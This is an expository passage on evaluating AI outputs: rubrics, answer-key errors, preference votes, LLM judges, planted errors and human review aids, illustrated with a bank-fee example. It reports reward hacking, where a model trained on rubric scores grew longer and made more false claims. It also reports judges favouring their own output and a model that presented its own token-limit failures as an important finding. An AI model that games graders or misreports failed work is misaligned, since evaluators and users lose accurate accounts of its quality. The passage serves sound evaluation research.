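A text can also score well if it meets every item in the rubric but is bad in other ways. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to get high rubric scores on medical and scientific questions. They then asked three leading models of the time to compare Qwen's replies from before and after the training, once with the rubrics and once without.

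For the medical model trained with the more accurate of two graders, the judges preferred the new reply on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, they preferred the old reply on 78.4%. They also rated five qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
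| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics are probably the reason. About 90% of their weight rewarded replies for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and under 9% rewarded them for being accurate or leaving something out. In HealthBench the split is more even, at 76% and 22.5%. A rubric writer can list the facts that a reply should include, but not all the ways it could mislead or ramble. During training, the replies grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

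The experiment doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't try training with better-balanced rubrics. The verdicts on quality also came from models, which have their own preferences. But the same three models reversed their preference when they judged without the rubric, so the rubrics probably left out qualities that the models otherwise favor. A rubric that nobody trains on should be safer, because a model can't learn to exploit the gaps in a rubric if it has never been rewarded for its score on it.

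Designers have tried to close some of these gaps. *FinProBench* subtracts points for catastrophic failures even when the rest of the answer is good, and it includes chains of reasoning in which later answers depend on earlier ones. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor with 525 cases from clinicians' work, adjusts its scores for the length of the reply (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

The bank's rubric needs its penalty for the same reason. If the assistant replies, "The fee is €3, though for €100 you pay €2," a grader could tick "states that the fee is €3" and award five points. Only the penalty in the rubric's last line would cancel them.

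### Before or after reading the outputs

Myers wanted testers to decide on the expected result before seeing any output, so that a plausible wrong answer can't influence them. Huyen similarly recommends defining the criteria for an AI application before building it and keeping the evaluation fixed, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a change in the score came from the application or the evaluation.

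Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people struggle to do this. They watched nine practitioners use a tool called EvalGen to judge a model that extracted names from tweets. EvalGen suggests criteria, asks the user to grade some outputs as good or bad, and picks automatic checks that match the grades. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but worked out those criteria only as they graded. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and saw two kinds.

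Some participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output. EvalGen didn't let them go back and add them, so they had to finish the round and start a new one.

Participants also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first failed any output with an extracted item that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most items were proper nouns. Another, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," had to rethink what the hashtag criterion should forbid after noticing that the model sometimes copied a hashtag and sometimes gave only the name inside it.

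Shankar and colleagues treat both changes as evidence that nobody can fully settle criteria in advance, but the two affect the standard differently. Adding a criterion for an unforeseen error closes a gap in the rubric. Moving from "all" to "most" because the model often fails is close to what Myers warned about, since the output has changed the reader's idea of what is correct. That change may have been sensible if a few stray words did no harm, but the reason for it has to come from what the user needs. The study had no independent measure of whether the revised criteria were better than the original ones.

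Nine people on one assigned task can't show how common drift is either. They had little time to think about the task beforehand, but Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because the criteria changed in response to the outputs. Another study gives some reason to think that criteria can settle. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes experts who drafted criteria for a chatbot, compared its outputs with automatic ratings, and later used the chatbot themselves. Using it led to no major changes in the structure of the criteria, but by then the experts had already seen many outputs.

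Raters' standards can shift even when the written criteria stay the same. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports that scientists judged AI-generated research ideas by different standards in two waves of rating. A system can then seem to improve, or seem not to, only because the raters' standards have changed.

At the bank, each side is right about different lines of the rubric. The €3 fee is in the fee schedule, so reading the assistant's answers before looking it up doesn't help the reviewer. But few people would think in advance to forbid the assistant from promising refunds the bank doesn't offer, so a reviewer who finds such a promise in the tenth reply should add a line about it.

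The usual compromise uses two samples:

1. Write down everything that can be looked up, such as the fee, before reading any output.
2. Read a first sample, perhaps 50 replies, and add or reword criteria.
3. Freeze the rubric.
4. Score a fresh sample with it, and report only that score.
5. If the fresh sample reveals another kind of error, save it for the next version of the rubric, and rescore the older replies before comparing results.

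*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an automated way to develop rubrics for evaluating AI agents. A program uses one set of cases to search for a good rubric, then freezes its wording and applies it to cases not used in the search.

The fresh sample prevents the rubric from fitting quirks in the first 50 replies, but the team can still lower the standard. If the team relaxes a criterion because ten of the 50 replies failed it, similar replies in the fresh sample will pass too. The bank therefore needs to record each change and the reason for it, and should not relax a criterion just because the assistant often fails it.

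### When the answer key is wrong

Fixing the expected result in advance helps only if that result is right. If the bank's answer key gives €2 for the €100 withdrawal, the test rejects every assistant that correctly says €3.

In February 2026 OpenAI found many such errors in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 programming problems. Each problem comes from a real bug report in an open-source project. A model gets the report and the code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fixed code passes hidden tests. OpenAI had assembled the benchmark in 2024 to get rid of faulty problems, and three engineers reviewed each candidate.

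For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and required a particular way of writing the correction. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned. A correct solution with a different name failed.
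- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that nobody had asked for. In one case the original programmer had fixed three faults at once. The description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit were all sound. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 95 problems unsolved. Many of those failures may therefore have been due to the tests.

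Such tests can also pass a model that has seen the original solution and fail an equally good programmer who hasn't. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

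Experts make mistakes in answer keys even when they have solved the problems themselves. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, collected from specialists who also supplied the solutions. The answers are numbers, which avoids disputes about equivalent formulas, and they are hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several problems wrong. When the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and every corrected solution matched the model's answer. Its final score was 49 out of 50. For two other problems, the researchers had to accept more than one answer because the question hadn't fixed a convention.

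Wrong keys matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the keys in a test are wrong, and that no answer, right or wrong, ever happens to match a wrong key:

| Answers that are really right | Measured score | Share of marked errors that are really right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 7% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 31% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 71% |

Nearly all the answers marked wrong for a weak model really are wrong, so the tester can ignore errors in the answer key, but most of those marked wrong for the strongest model in the table are marked wrong because of an error in the key.

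Audits of other benchmarks have found similar problems. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that correcting faulty questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from experts, raised the scores of eight models by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. Errors also spread, because designers build new benchmarks from old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that some wrong answers had been copied unchanged from earlier collections. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined benchmarks that ask models to apply written rules and found that a program can make the same mistake as the answer key it is supposed to check.

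An obvious way to find wrong answer keys is to check where good models disagree with them. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys of 612 medical questions, and a second reviewer tried to defend each key it flagged. The objection held up for 125 questions. Removing these raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points and left their order almost unchanged. On 94 questions, no model gave the keyed answer but at least eight chose the same alternative, and the objection held up for 59 of these. However, models did the auditing, and they may share a mistake with the models under test.

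Checking only the disagreements also biases the score upward, because an answer marked wrong can be changed to right, but nobody re-examines an answer that matches the key. Chandra and colleagues' numerical answers make an accidental match unlikely, though a specialist and a model could both use the same faulty formula. The medical audit included 60 randomly chosen questions that all twelve models had answered in line with the key, and mixed them in with the rest. The bank could do the same by looking up the fee for some of the questions on which the assistant and the answer key agree, since both might wrongly give €2.

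## Preference votes and model judges

Reference answers and rubrics require someone to write down what a good reply contains. Comparing replies takes less preparation, because a reader only has to pick the better of two answers to the same question. Chatbot Arena collects such votes from the public. A tester who can't find enough readers can use an LLM judge, a language model asked to compare or grade outputs.

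### Turning votes into scores

The usual way to turn votes into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor a score *s*, and the scores predict how often one will beat another:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(*s*_B − *s*_A)).

If assistant A has a score of 1.2 and assistant B has 0.4, A should win 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or 69%, of the votes between them. The tester has the votes and wants the scores, so a program searches for the scores that make the observed votes most probable. With only two assistants, the gap between their scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their wins, so 69 wins against 31 give a gap of ln(69/31) ≈ 0.8. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the gaps. Leaderboards often use the chess rating scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so a gap of 0.8 becomes about 139 points.

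The model also predicts votes for pairs that nobody has compared. If A leads B by 0.8 and B leads C by 0.8, A leads C by 1.6 and should win 83% of the votes. This prediction can be wrong. Readers might prefer A to B because its answers are shorter, B to C because its answers are friendlier, and C to A for some other reason. The model can't represent this cycle because it gives each assistant a single score.

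### What a vote measures

A vote measures which answer the voter prefers. Suppose one assistant correctly tells the bank's customers that withdrawing €100 abroad costs €3. Another says €2, shows the calculation and offers further help. Customers who don't know about the minimum fee may well choose the longer, friendlier reply with the lower fee. If 69 out of 100 do, the assistant with the wrong answer leads by 0.8. That lead accurately measures their preference, and more votes would only make the measurement more precise. Voting would still produce a winner if both assistants gave the wrong answer of €2.

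Presentation affects votes on public leaderboards too. In 2024 the operators of Chatbot Arena introduced "style control", which adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for the length of the answers and their use of headings, lists and bold type. With length alone, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B + *βz*)).

Here *z* is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and *β* is how strongly voters favour length. The program estimates both *β* and the scores from the votes. If A's extra length accounts for 0.5 of its 0.8 lead, A would win only 57% of the votes against answers of equal length. Length mattered far more than the other features. After the correction, small models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 rose.

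AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that uses a GPT-4 model as the judge, also favored longer replies. Its designers compared a model's ordinary replies with replies it wrote under different instructions. The new replies won 64% of the comparisons when the model was asked for as much detail as possible, and 23% when it was asked to be concise. Correcting for length narrowed the range to 42–52%.

These corrections can take deserved credit away from a reply that is longer for a good reason, such as explaining the minimum charge. They also don't check the facts. When two replies have the same length and format, the vote between €2 and €3 still depends on what the voter knows about the fee.

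### How a model judges

An LLM judge receives the question, one or two answers and some instructions. *TrustJudge* (2025) contains a typical prompt for comparing two answers. It tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with A, B or C, where C means a tie. Considering detail while ignoring length is hard, because more detailed answers are usually longer. The prompt also supplies no facts for checking accuracy, so the judge has to rely on what it learned in training.

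In single grading, the judge scores one answer on its own. *OPENLGAUGE* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) uses five models to look for one kind of flaw, such as wordiness. Each model marks the faulty passages, explains them, rates their severity from 1 to 5 and grades the whole answer from "Unacceptable" to "Excellent". The final score is the average of the five grades, and a sixth model merges the explanations. In one example, an answer about a character's mission in a story opened by saying it was based on the summary provided, then repeated itself, and it got 3 out of 5 for conciseness.

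The method's scores had an average correlation of 0.68 with human ratings on two collections of summaries, compared with 0.30 for BERTScore and 0.19 for a version of ROUGE. The judges had the original texts, so they could compare each summary with its source. A judge of the bank's assistant can't check answers against a source in this way unless the bank gives it the fee schedule.

Comparisons suit a tester who wants to know which of two versions is better, but many versions require far more judgements. Comparing 20 versions in every possible pair takes 190 judgements per question, while grading each one takes 20. However, a judge who grades answers one at a time may give most of them the same mark. The two methods can also give contradictory results. A judge may grade one answer 4 and another 3, then prefer the lower-scoring answer when comparing them directly. The bank needs a single grade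 to decide whether a reply can go to a customer, because the better of two replies may still be wrong.

### Position, style and familiarity

To measure position bias, a tester shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders. If the judge picks the correct answer 90% of the time when it comes first and 80% when it comes second, the bias is 10 percentage points. The tester can reduce its effect by always asking in both orders and counting a tie when the verdict changes.

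The order of the answers seems to have little effect on some recent model judges. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) cites a 2026 study in which Soumik tested five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and found a position bias of at most 0.04 but a style bias of 0.76 to 0.92.

Ballı also measured style bias in three model judges from 2026: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2. Each judge saw the same correct answer twice, once as plain text and once with a bullet point in front of it, and had to choose the more faithful version. The table shows how often each judge chose the version with the bullet point.

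| Judge | English answers of one or two words | Turkish answers of 16 words or more |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 24% | 81% |
| Gemini | 0% | 0% |
| GLM | 90% | 65% |

Language doesn't explain the differences, because very short Turkish answers gave a pattern similar to the English ones. DeepSeek disliked bullet points in short answers and liked them in long ones, so a tester who tried only one length would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. However, Ballı always showed the two versions in the same order, so some of the apparent preference for a style may have been for a position.

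Judges also favour their own output. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of judges for a dental hygiene coach, cites research showing that models recognise and prefer text they wrote. Later work linked this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, so judges may also favour text from other models. At the bank, a judge built on the same model as the assistant could favour the €2 reply because it is worded as the judge would have worded it.

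Using several judges can help when their biases differ. The dental study cites evidence that a panel of small judges from different model families can agree with human raters more closely than one large judge. But Ballı cites a 2025 study in which using several agents as judges made biases worse.

### Agreement depends on whom you ask

Developers often defend a judge by reporting how well it agrees with people. In an early and influential result, strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat tasks more than 80% of the time. This shows that judges can predict votes, but a judge that misses a wrong fee can still agree perfectly with voters who missed it too.

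How well a model judge agrees with people can depend heavily on which people are chosen. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries rated by both three experts and five crowdworkers. One judge's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers', and a judge 64 times as large didn't close the gap. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't rating at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's scores did, so the two groups seem to have valued different things.

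Even experts sometimes disagree about which answer to a specialist question is better. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), experts and a model judge chose the better of two answers in the experts' field. Dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and with the judge 64%. For mental health experts, the figures were 72% and 60%. Instructing the judge to act as an expert raised its agreement by 4 percentage points in both fields. The judge was an older model, but it is still useful to compare the two rates, because 64% agreement with experts is a better result if they agree with each other 75% of the time than if they always agree.

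A model judge can also be consistent without being accurate. The dental study describes research on two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

### When the judge can't answer the question itself

A judge without a reference answer has to work out the right answer, or at least recognise it. If it can't, its verdict may be worse than a guess. Suppose the judge calculates the bank's fee as a plain percentage. For the €100 withdrawal, it will accept the wrong fee, €2, and reject the right one, €3, so its miss rate and false alarm rate on that question are both 1, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

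Model judges agree with human annotators less often on questions the judges themselves get wrong. An overall agreement rate can hide this. If a judge can answer 80% of the questions and agrees with experts on 95% of those, but on only 55% of the rest, its overall agreement is 87%. Most of the assistant's errors may be on questions the judge also gets wrong, especially if the same company trained both models. In that case, the judge is less reliable on the wrong answers it is meant to catch than on the correct ones.

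A correct reference answer makes the task much easier, because the judge only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. It helps most on questions the judge couldn't answer alone. Even a small judge with a good human-written reference can agree with people more closely than a much stronger judge with a model-written one. Having the judge write its own reference is a poor substitute, because the reference will repeat the judge's mistakes. A judge that misses the minimum, for example, will write €2.

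*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges without references tend to give wrong answers too much credit. It also describes how judges that have only a reference mark correct answers wrong if the reference leaves them out. Averaging several judges doesn't help when they all have the same incomplete reference.

A judge may also ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and found that judges often failed to follow the replacements when they conflicted with what the models had learned in training. Some replacements were implausible, and it may be useful for a judge to question a reference that looks wrong, since answer keys do contain errors. But the bank sets its own fees, so a judge should apply its €3 minimum charge even if it has learned that many banks have none. The bank can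 test whether the judge does this by including some unusual but correct fees.

The problem is hard to avoid in fields where models themselves are weak. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, although the examiners expected more than 90%. When another LLM graded the models' work, its grades differed substantially from the examiners'. These models are all old now, but a bank that asks a model judge about its own unpublished rules may have much the same problem.

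### Testing the judge with planted errors

A tester can find out how many errors a judge misses by giving it answers whose correctness the tester already knows. The tester can collect real mistakes or plant new ones. This method also works for human reviewers, and Basili and Selby used it to measure how many visible faults testers overlooked.

Researchers who study model judges often have a model write the incorrect answers, and Ballı shows how this can go wrong. In that experiment, DeepSeek wrote a correct and an incorrect answer about each of several short Turkish texts, and three judges had to pick the correct one. One of the judges, GLM, did so only 64% of the time, compared with 96% on an English benchmark, which looked like a serious weakness in Turkish.

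The result held up under every check Ballı tried, appearing with 50 items and again with 500. Ballı first attributed it to how little Turkish GLM had probably seen in training. But in a controlled experiment, GLM got 61% right when DeepSeek had written the answers and 100% when Gemini had, which suggested that the cause was an interaction between GLM and the model that wrote the answers.

The real cause was a setting that limited outputs to five tokens. That was enough for a judge to write "A" or "B", but the limit also applied when DeepSeek wrote the wrong answers. When Ballı finally read them, none was usable: 81% began with a cut-off pleasantry such as "Of course", 12% repeated the correct answer word for word, and the rest were fragments. Gemini's answers had come through a different part of the program, which didn't have the limit. After Ballı fixed the setting, 98.8% of DeepSeek's wrong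 answers were usable, and GLM picked the correct answer every time in a test of 80 items.

A panel of judges would have made the fault harder to notice, because the majority vote of the three judges still picked the correct answer 96% of the time on the broken data.

Ballı blames the missing oracle. If a researcher asks a model to write wrong answers, no simple program can tell whether each one is what the researcher asked for. But a program can check wrong answers that were made by changing correct ones in a fixed way, because it can compare the two versions. Ballı demonstrated this with a program that was supposed to change the first number in each of 50 sentences but deliberately skipped 20 of them. Comparing the original and new versions immediately identified all 20.

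The fault in this demonstration, an unchanged sentence, is the easiest kind for a program to detect. The same comparison would have caught the 12% of DeepSeek's answers that repeated the correct one. A word count would have caught most of the others, since they averaged two words instead of twenty. But neither check would find a fluent "wrong" answer that happens to be right, so somebody has to read the answers.

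Even a mechanical change to a correct sentence may not introduce an error. If a program changes €100 to €90 in "Withdrawing €100 abroad costs €3", the sentence is still true, because the €3 minimum fee applies to both amounts. A judge that accepted it would be right, but the tester would wrongly count a miss. The bank should therefore change the fee instead of the amount, and use its fee rule to confirm that the new figure is wrong.

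If a model has to write the errors, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 examples from each model, language and prompt before calculating any statistics. Reading 13 examples gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty one if 30% are faulty, but it takes 44 if 10% are. Ballı also recommends reporting the average length of the answers and how many are fragments or copies.

At the bank, a tester could take 400 replies she has checked against the fee schedule, have a program put a wrong fee into 200 of them, and give all 400 to the judge in random order. Then *m* is the share of altered replies that the judge accepts, and *f* is the share of unaltered replies that it rejects.

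The planted errors need to resemble the real ones. Almost any judge will detect a fee of €300, so testing with such errors would underestimate *m*. Leaving out the minimum is a better error to plant because the assistant makes that error itself.

### Correcting a pass rate

Once the bank knows *m* and *f*, it can correct the share of answers that the judge accepts. Let *t* be the true share of correct answers and *q* the pass rate, meaning the share of all answers that the judge accepts. The judge accepts most of the correct answers and some of the wrong ones:

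*q* = *t*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *t*)*m*.

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*q* − *m*)/(1 − *f* − *m*).

Suppose the judge accepts 85% of the assistant's answers and has a false alarm rate of 5%. The true share then depends heavily on the miss rate:

| Miss rate *m* | True share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 87% |
| 0.4 | 82% |
| 0.6 | 71% |
| 0.8 | 33% |

So a good assistant and a very bad one can both get an 85% pass rate. If *m* + *f* equals 1, the judge accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and the true share of correct answers can't be calculated from the pass rate. If the calculated share is negative or above 100%, the error rates don't fit these answers or the sample was too small.

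The estimate depends on how accurately *m* is measured. If the judge accepts 20 of 50 planted errors, *m* is 0.4, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.14, so the true share could be anywhere from about 76% to 86%. With 200 planted errors, the range narrows to between 79% and 84%. These ranges account only for chance error in measuring *m*. If the planted errors were too obvious and gave *m* = 0.1 when it is really 0.6, the bank would report 88% instead of 71%.

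A model judge can also be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with those of human raters, who had the official answer and the relevant documents.

| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The people accepted 72% of the answers and rejected 28%. The judge accepted wrong answers amounting to 0.9% of the total, so *m* is 0.9/28, or about 3%. It rejected correct answers amounting to 10.8% of the total, so *f* is 10.8/72, or 15%. Many of these were factually right but not specific enough for the judge. Its overall pass rate was therefore 62%, which was too low. If the same judge passed 70% of another model's answers and made errors at the same rates, the corrected figure would be about 82%.

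That condition often fails when the tester compares two models. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of the answers from each of two assistants, with a false alarm rate of 5% for both. If it misses 40% of the first assistant's errors and 60% of the second's, perhaps because the second's style is more familiar, the true shares of correct answers are 82% and 71%. The bank would see a tie, so it needs to measure *m* separately for each assistant. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's error rates into the estimate in a similar way, and can allow for different rates in different groups of outputs.

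A tester can also check a judge's past verdicts. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), one person marked 200 answers, half of which the judge had accepted and half rejected, without seeing its verdicts. *Adapt or Calibrate?* then used the same answers to see whether other judges erred by being too strict or too lenient. An equal split makes it easy to examine both kinds of verdict, but the tester has to weight the results before calculating a miss rate.

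Suppose the bank's judge accepted 85% of all answers. An employee checks 100 accepted answers and 100 rejected ones, and finds 15 wrong among the accepted and 80 wrong among the rejected. Wrongly accepted answers therefore make up 0.85 × 0.15 = 12.75% of all answers, and rightly rejected ones make up 0.15 × 0.80 = 12%, so the miss rate *m* is 12.75 / (12.75 + 12), or about 52%. Dividing 15 by 95 would give 16%, which is far too low because it ignores that the bank has many more accepted answers than rejected ones. The true share of correct answers, from the same checks, is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.20, or about 75%.

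All these corrections need answers that somebody has checked. If the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no correction method can cut the number of checked answers needed for a given precision by more than half. This is a mathematical limit, and the saving in practice tends to be smaller. The limit matters most for the newest models, because there may be no judge more accurate than they are.

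### Grading by hand

The alternative is to have experts do the grading. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has done this with tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round in which six models each attempted 11 tasks, such as designing a chart, writing a short research report and planning an experiment. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. Epoch then judged the results by the standards it sets for its staff.

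*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. It counts this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met mainly the easier criteria. For example, they could suggest promising research questions but had trouble turning them into useful experiments.

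One of the errors closely resembles Ballı's. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A grader who checked only for a clear finding would have given the report credit. Someone had to ask why the answers were missing to recognise the mistake.

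In November Epoch tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The two are about equal on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (see also Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that when people graded the two models' work by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees on any task.

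One likely reason for the difference is that benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to mark. In the October round, the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgement, so two models that do equally well on clearly defined work could still differ widely on the rest. The gap may be specific to Epoch, whose staff chose the tasks and the standards, and another employer might rank the two models the other way round. With as few tasks as in October, one or two could also account for much of the difference.

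Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. If Epoch had let the models do the grading, they would have chosen some of the weaker work.

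## Helping human reviewers find what is wrong

When no program can check an answer, a person has to judge it. Asking reviewers "What is wrong here?" instead of "Is this okay?" should help them miss fewer errors, but it may also lead to more false alarms.

### Lists of possible problems

Bach and Bolton treat oracles as fallible rules of thumb and list eight. According to Kaner's summary in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, testers expect a product to be consistent with its history, its purpose, comparable products, other parts of the same product, claims made about it, users' expectations, the image its maker wants to project, and standards or regulations. An inconsistency suggests a problem but doesn't prove there is one.

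Here is how five of these rules might work on the assistant's answer that withdrawing €100 abroad costs €2:

| Consistent with | What the reviewer looks at | What he learns |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | The fee schedule | There is a €3 minimum |
| History | Last month's charges for €100 withdrawals | Customers paid €3 |
| The rest of the product | The fee calculator on the bank's website | €3, if its programmers included the minimum |
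| Comparable products | Other banks' fees | Some have a minimum, so this bank might too |
| Users' expectations | What customers hope to pay | €2 looks fine |

The list doesn't contain the right fee, but most of these lines send the reviewer to a place where he might find it.

The rules come from practice, and Kaner knew of no empirical research showing that testers make these comparisons in their heads. He found the list useful for explaining a bug after finding it, but when his students had to design automated tests on exams, they repeatedly recited the eight consistencies instead of proposing a specific check, even when instructed not to. A reviewer at the bank could make the same mistake by writing "consistent with claims" on a form without opening the fee schedule.

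Bach and Bolton also keep a list of 18 failure patterns they have seen in language models. Several fit the bank's assistant:

- **Negligence:** it leaves out something important, such as the minimum.
- **Incuriosity:** it doesn't ask which card the customer has.
- **Arrogance:** it confidently states something untrue, especially when the user doubts it.
- **Placation:** it changes its answer as soon as the user shows concern.

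The last two suggest a quick experiment, in which the reviewer replies "Are you sure?" and sees whether the assistant insists on €2 or switches to €3. The reviewer should also try this on a correct answer, because an assistant that abandons every answer when questioned hasn't found its mistake.

In slides for a 2024 talk, *What Are We Thinking in the Age of AI?*, Bolton and Bach describe some of their own trials. Bach asked ChatGPT 4,080 times to put simple test data into a standard format, and it failed 57% of the time. Such trials show that models fail in these ways, but they don't show that having the list helps reviewers notice more failures. The slides also show how long a close review can take. The two men spent 30 to 40 hours reviewing one demonstration in which ChatGPT wrote test cases and discussed testing.

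### Answering before seeing the model's answer

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept an answer. For example, reviewers may have to answer the question themselves first, or wait before they see the model's answer.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of holding back an AI's suggestions with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

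When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw it immediately picked the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the three forcing designs combined (a difference of 0.36 standard deviations). Forcing raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27% (0.66 standard deviations). But people without AI got 49% right on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

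Across all questions, the forcing designs brought no significant gain: people got 57% right with them and 56% without. Since three quarters of the suggestions were correct, these averages imply that people with a forcing design followed correct suggestions less often, about 67% of the time instead of 72%. That calculation is rough, because the researchers adjusted the averages for differences between participants, but it suggests that forcing led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions and reject more correct ones. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than the other two.

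*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested that version alone. Nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays with a program that flagged possible findings. One group saw the flags immediately, and the other recorded a provisional diagnosis first. The table compares both experiments but, for the X-rays, includes only findings on which radiologists usually agree. As before, the multiplier is (1 − *f*)/*m*, the factor by which acceptance raises the odds that an answer is correct.

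| Task and design | Wrong advice accepted (*m*) | Correct advice rejected (*f*) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals, suggestion shown immediately | 64% | about 28% | 1.1 |
| Meals, with forcing | 48% | about 33% | 1.4 |
| X-rays, flags shown immediately | 38% | 4% | 2.5 |
| X-rays, own diagnosis first | 34% | 6% | 2.8 |

The X-ray differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they are in the same direction. Radiologists who had already committed themselves revised only 70 of 10,560 findings after seeing the program's flags, although the program was more accurate than they were.

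Reviewers may dislike forcing even when it takes no extra time. Both groups of radiologists spent an average of just over three minutes on each image, but those who answered first rated the program's effect on their speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for the others. In the meal experiment, people found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. If the bank lets reviewers choose the screen they like most, they may choose the one that helps them least in finding errors.

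Reviewers gain less from answering before they see the model's answer when the model is usually right. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 doctors work through difficult cases with a customised GPT-4. Doctors who consulted the model from the start scored 85%, and those who wrote their own answers first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the model's answer first did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points. The model alone scored at least 87%, so following it was usually a good idea. The trial measured total scores and doesn't show how often doctors accepted a wrong suggestion.

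In the same study, doctors who answered before consulting the model pasted their answers into it along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering their answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't. A reviewer who wants an independent second opinion should therefore leave their own out of the prompt.

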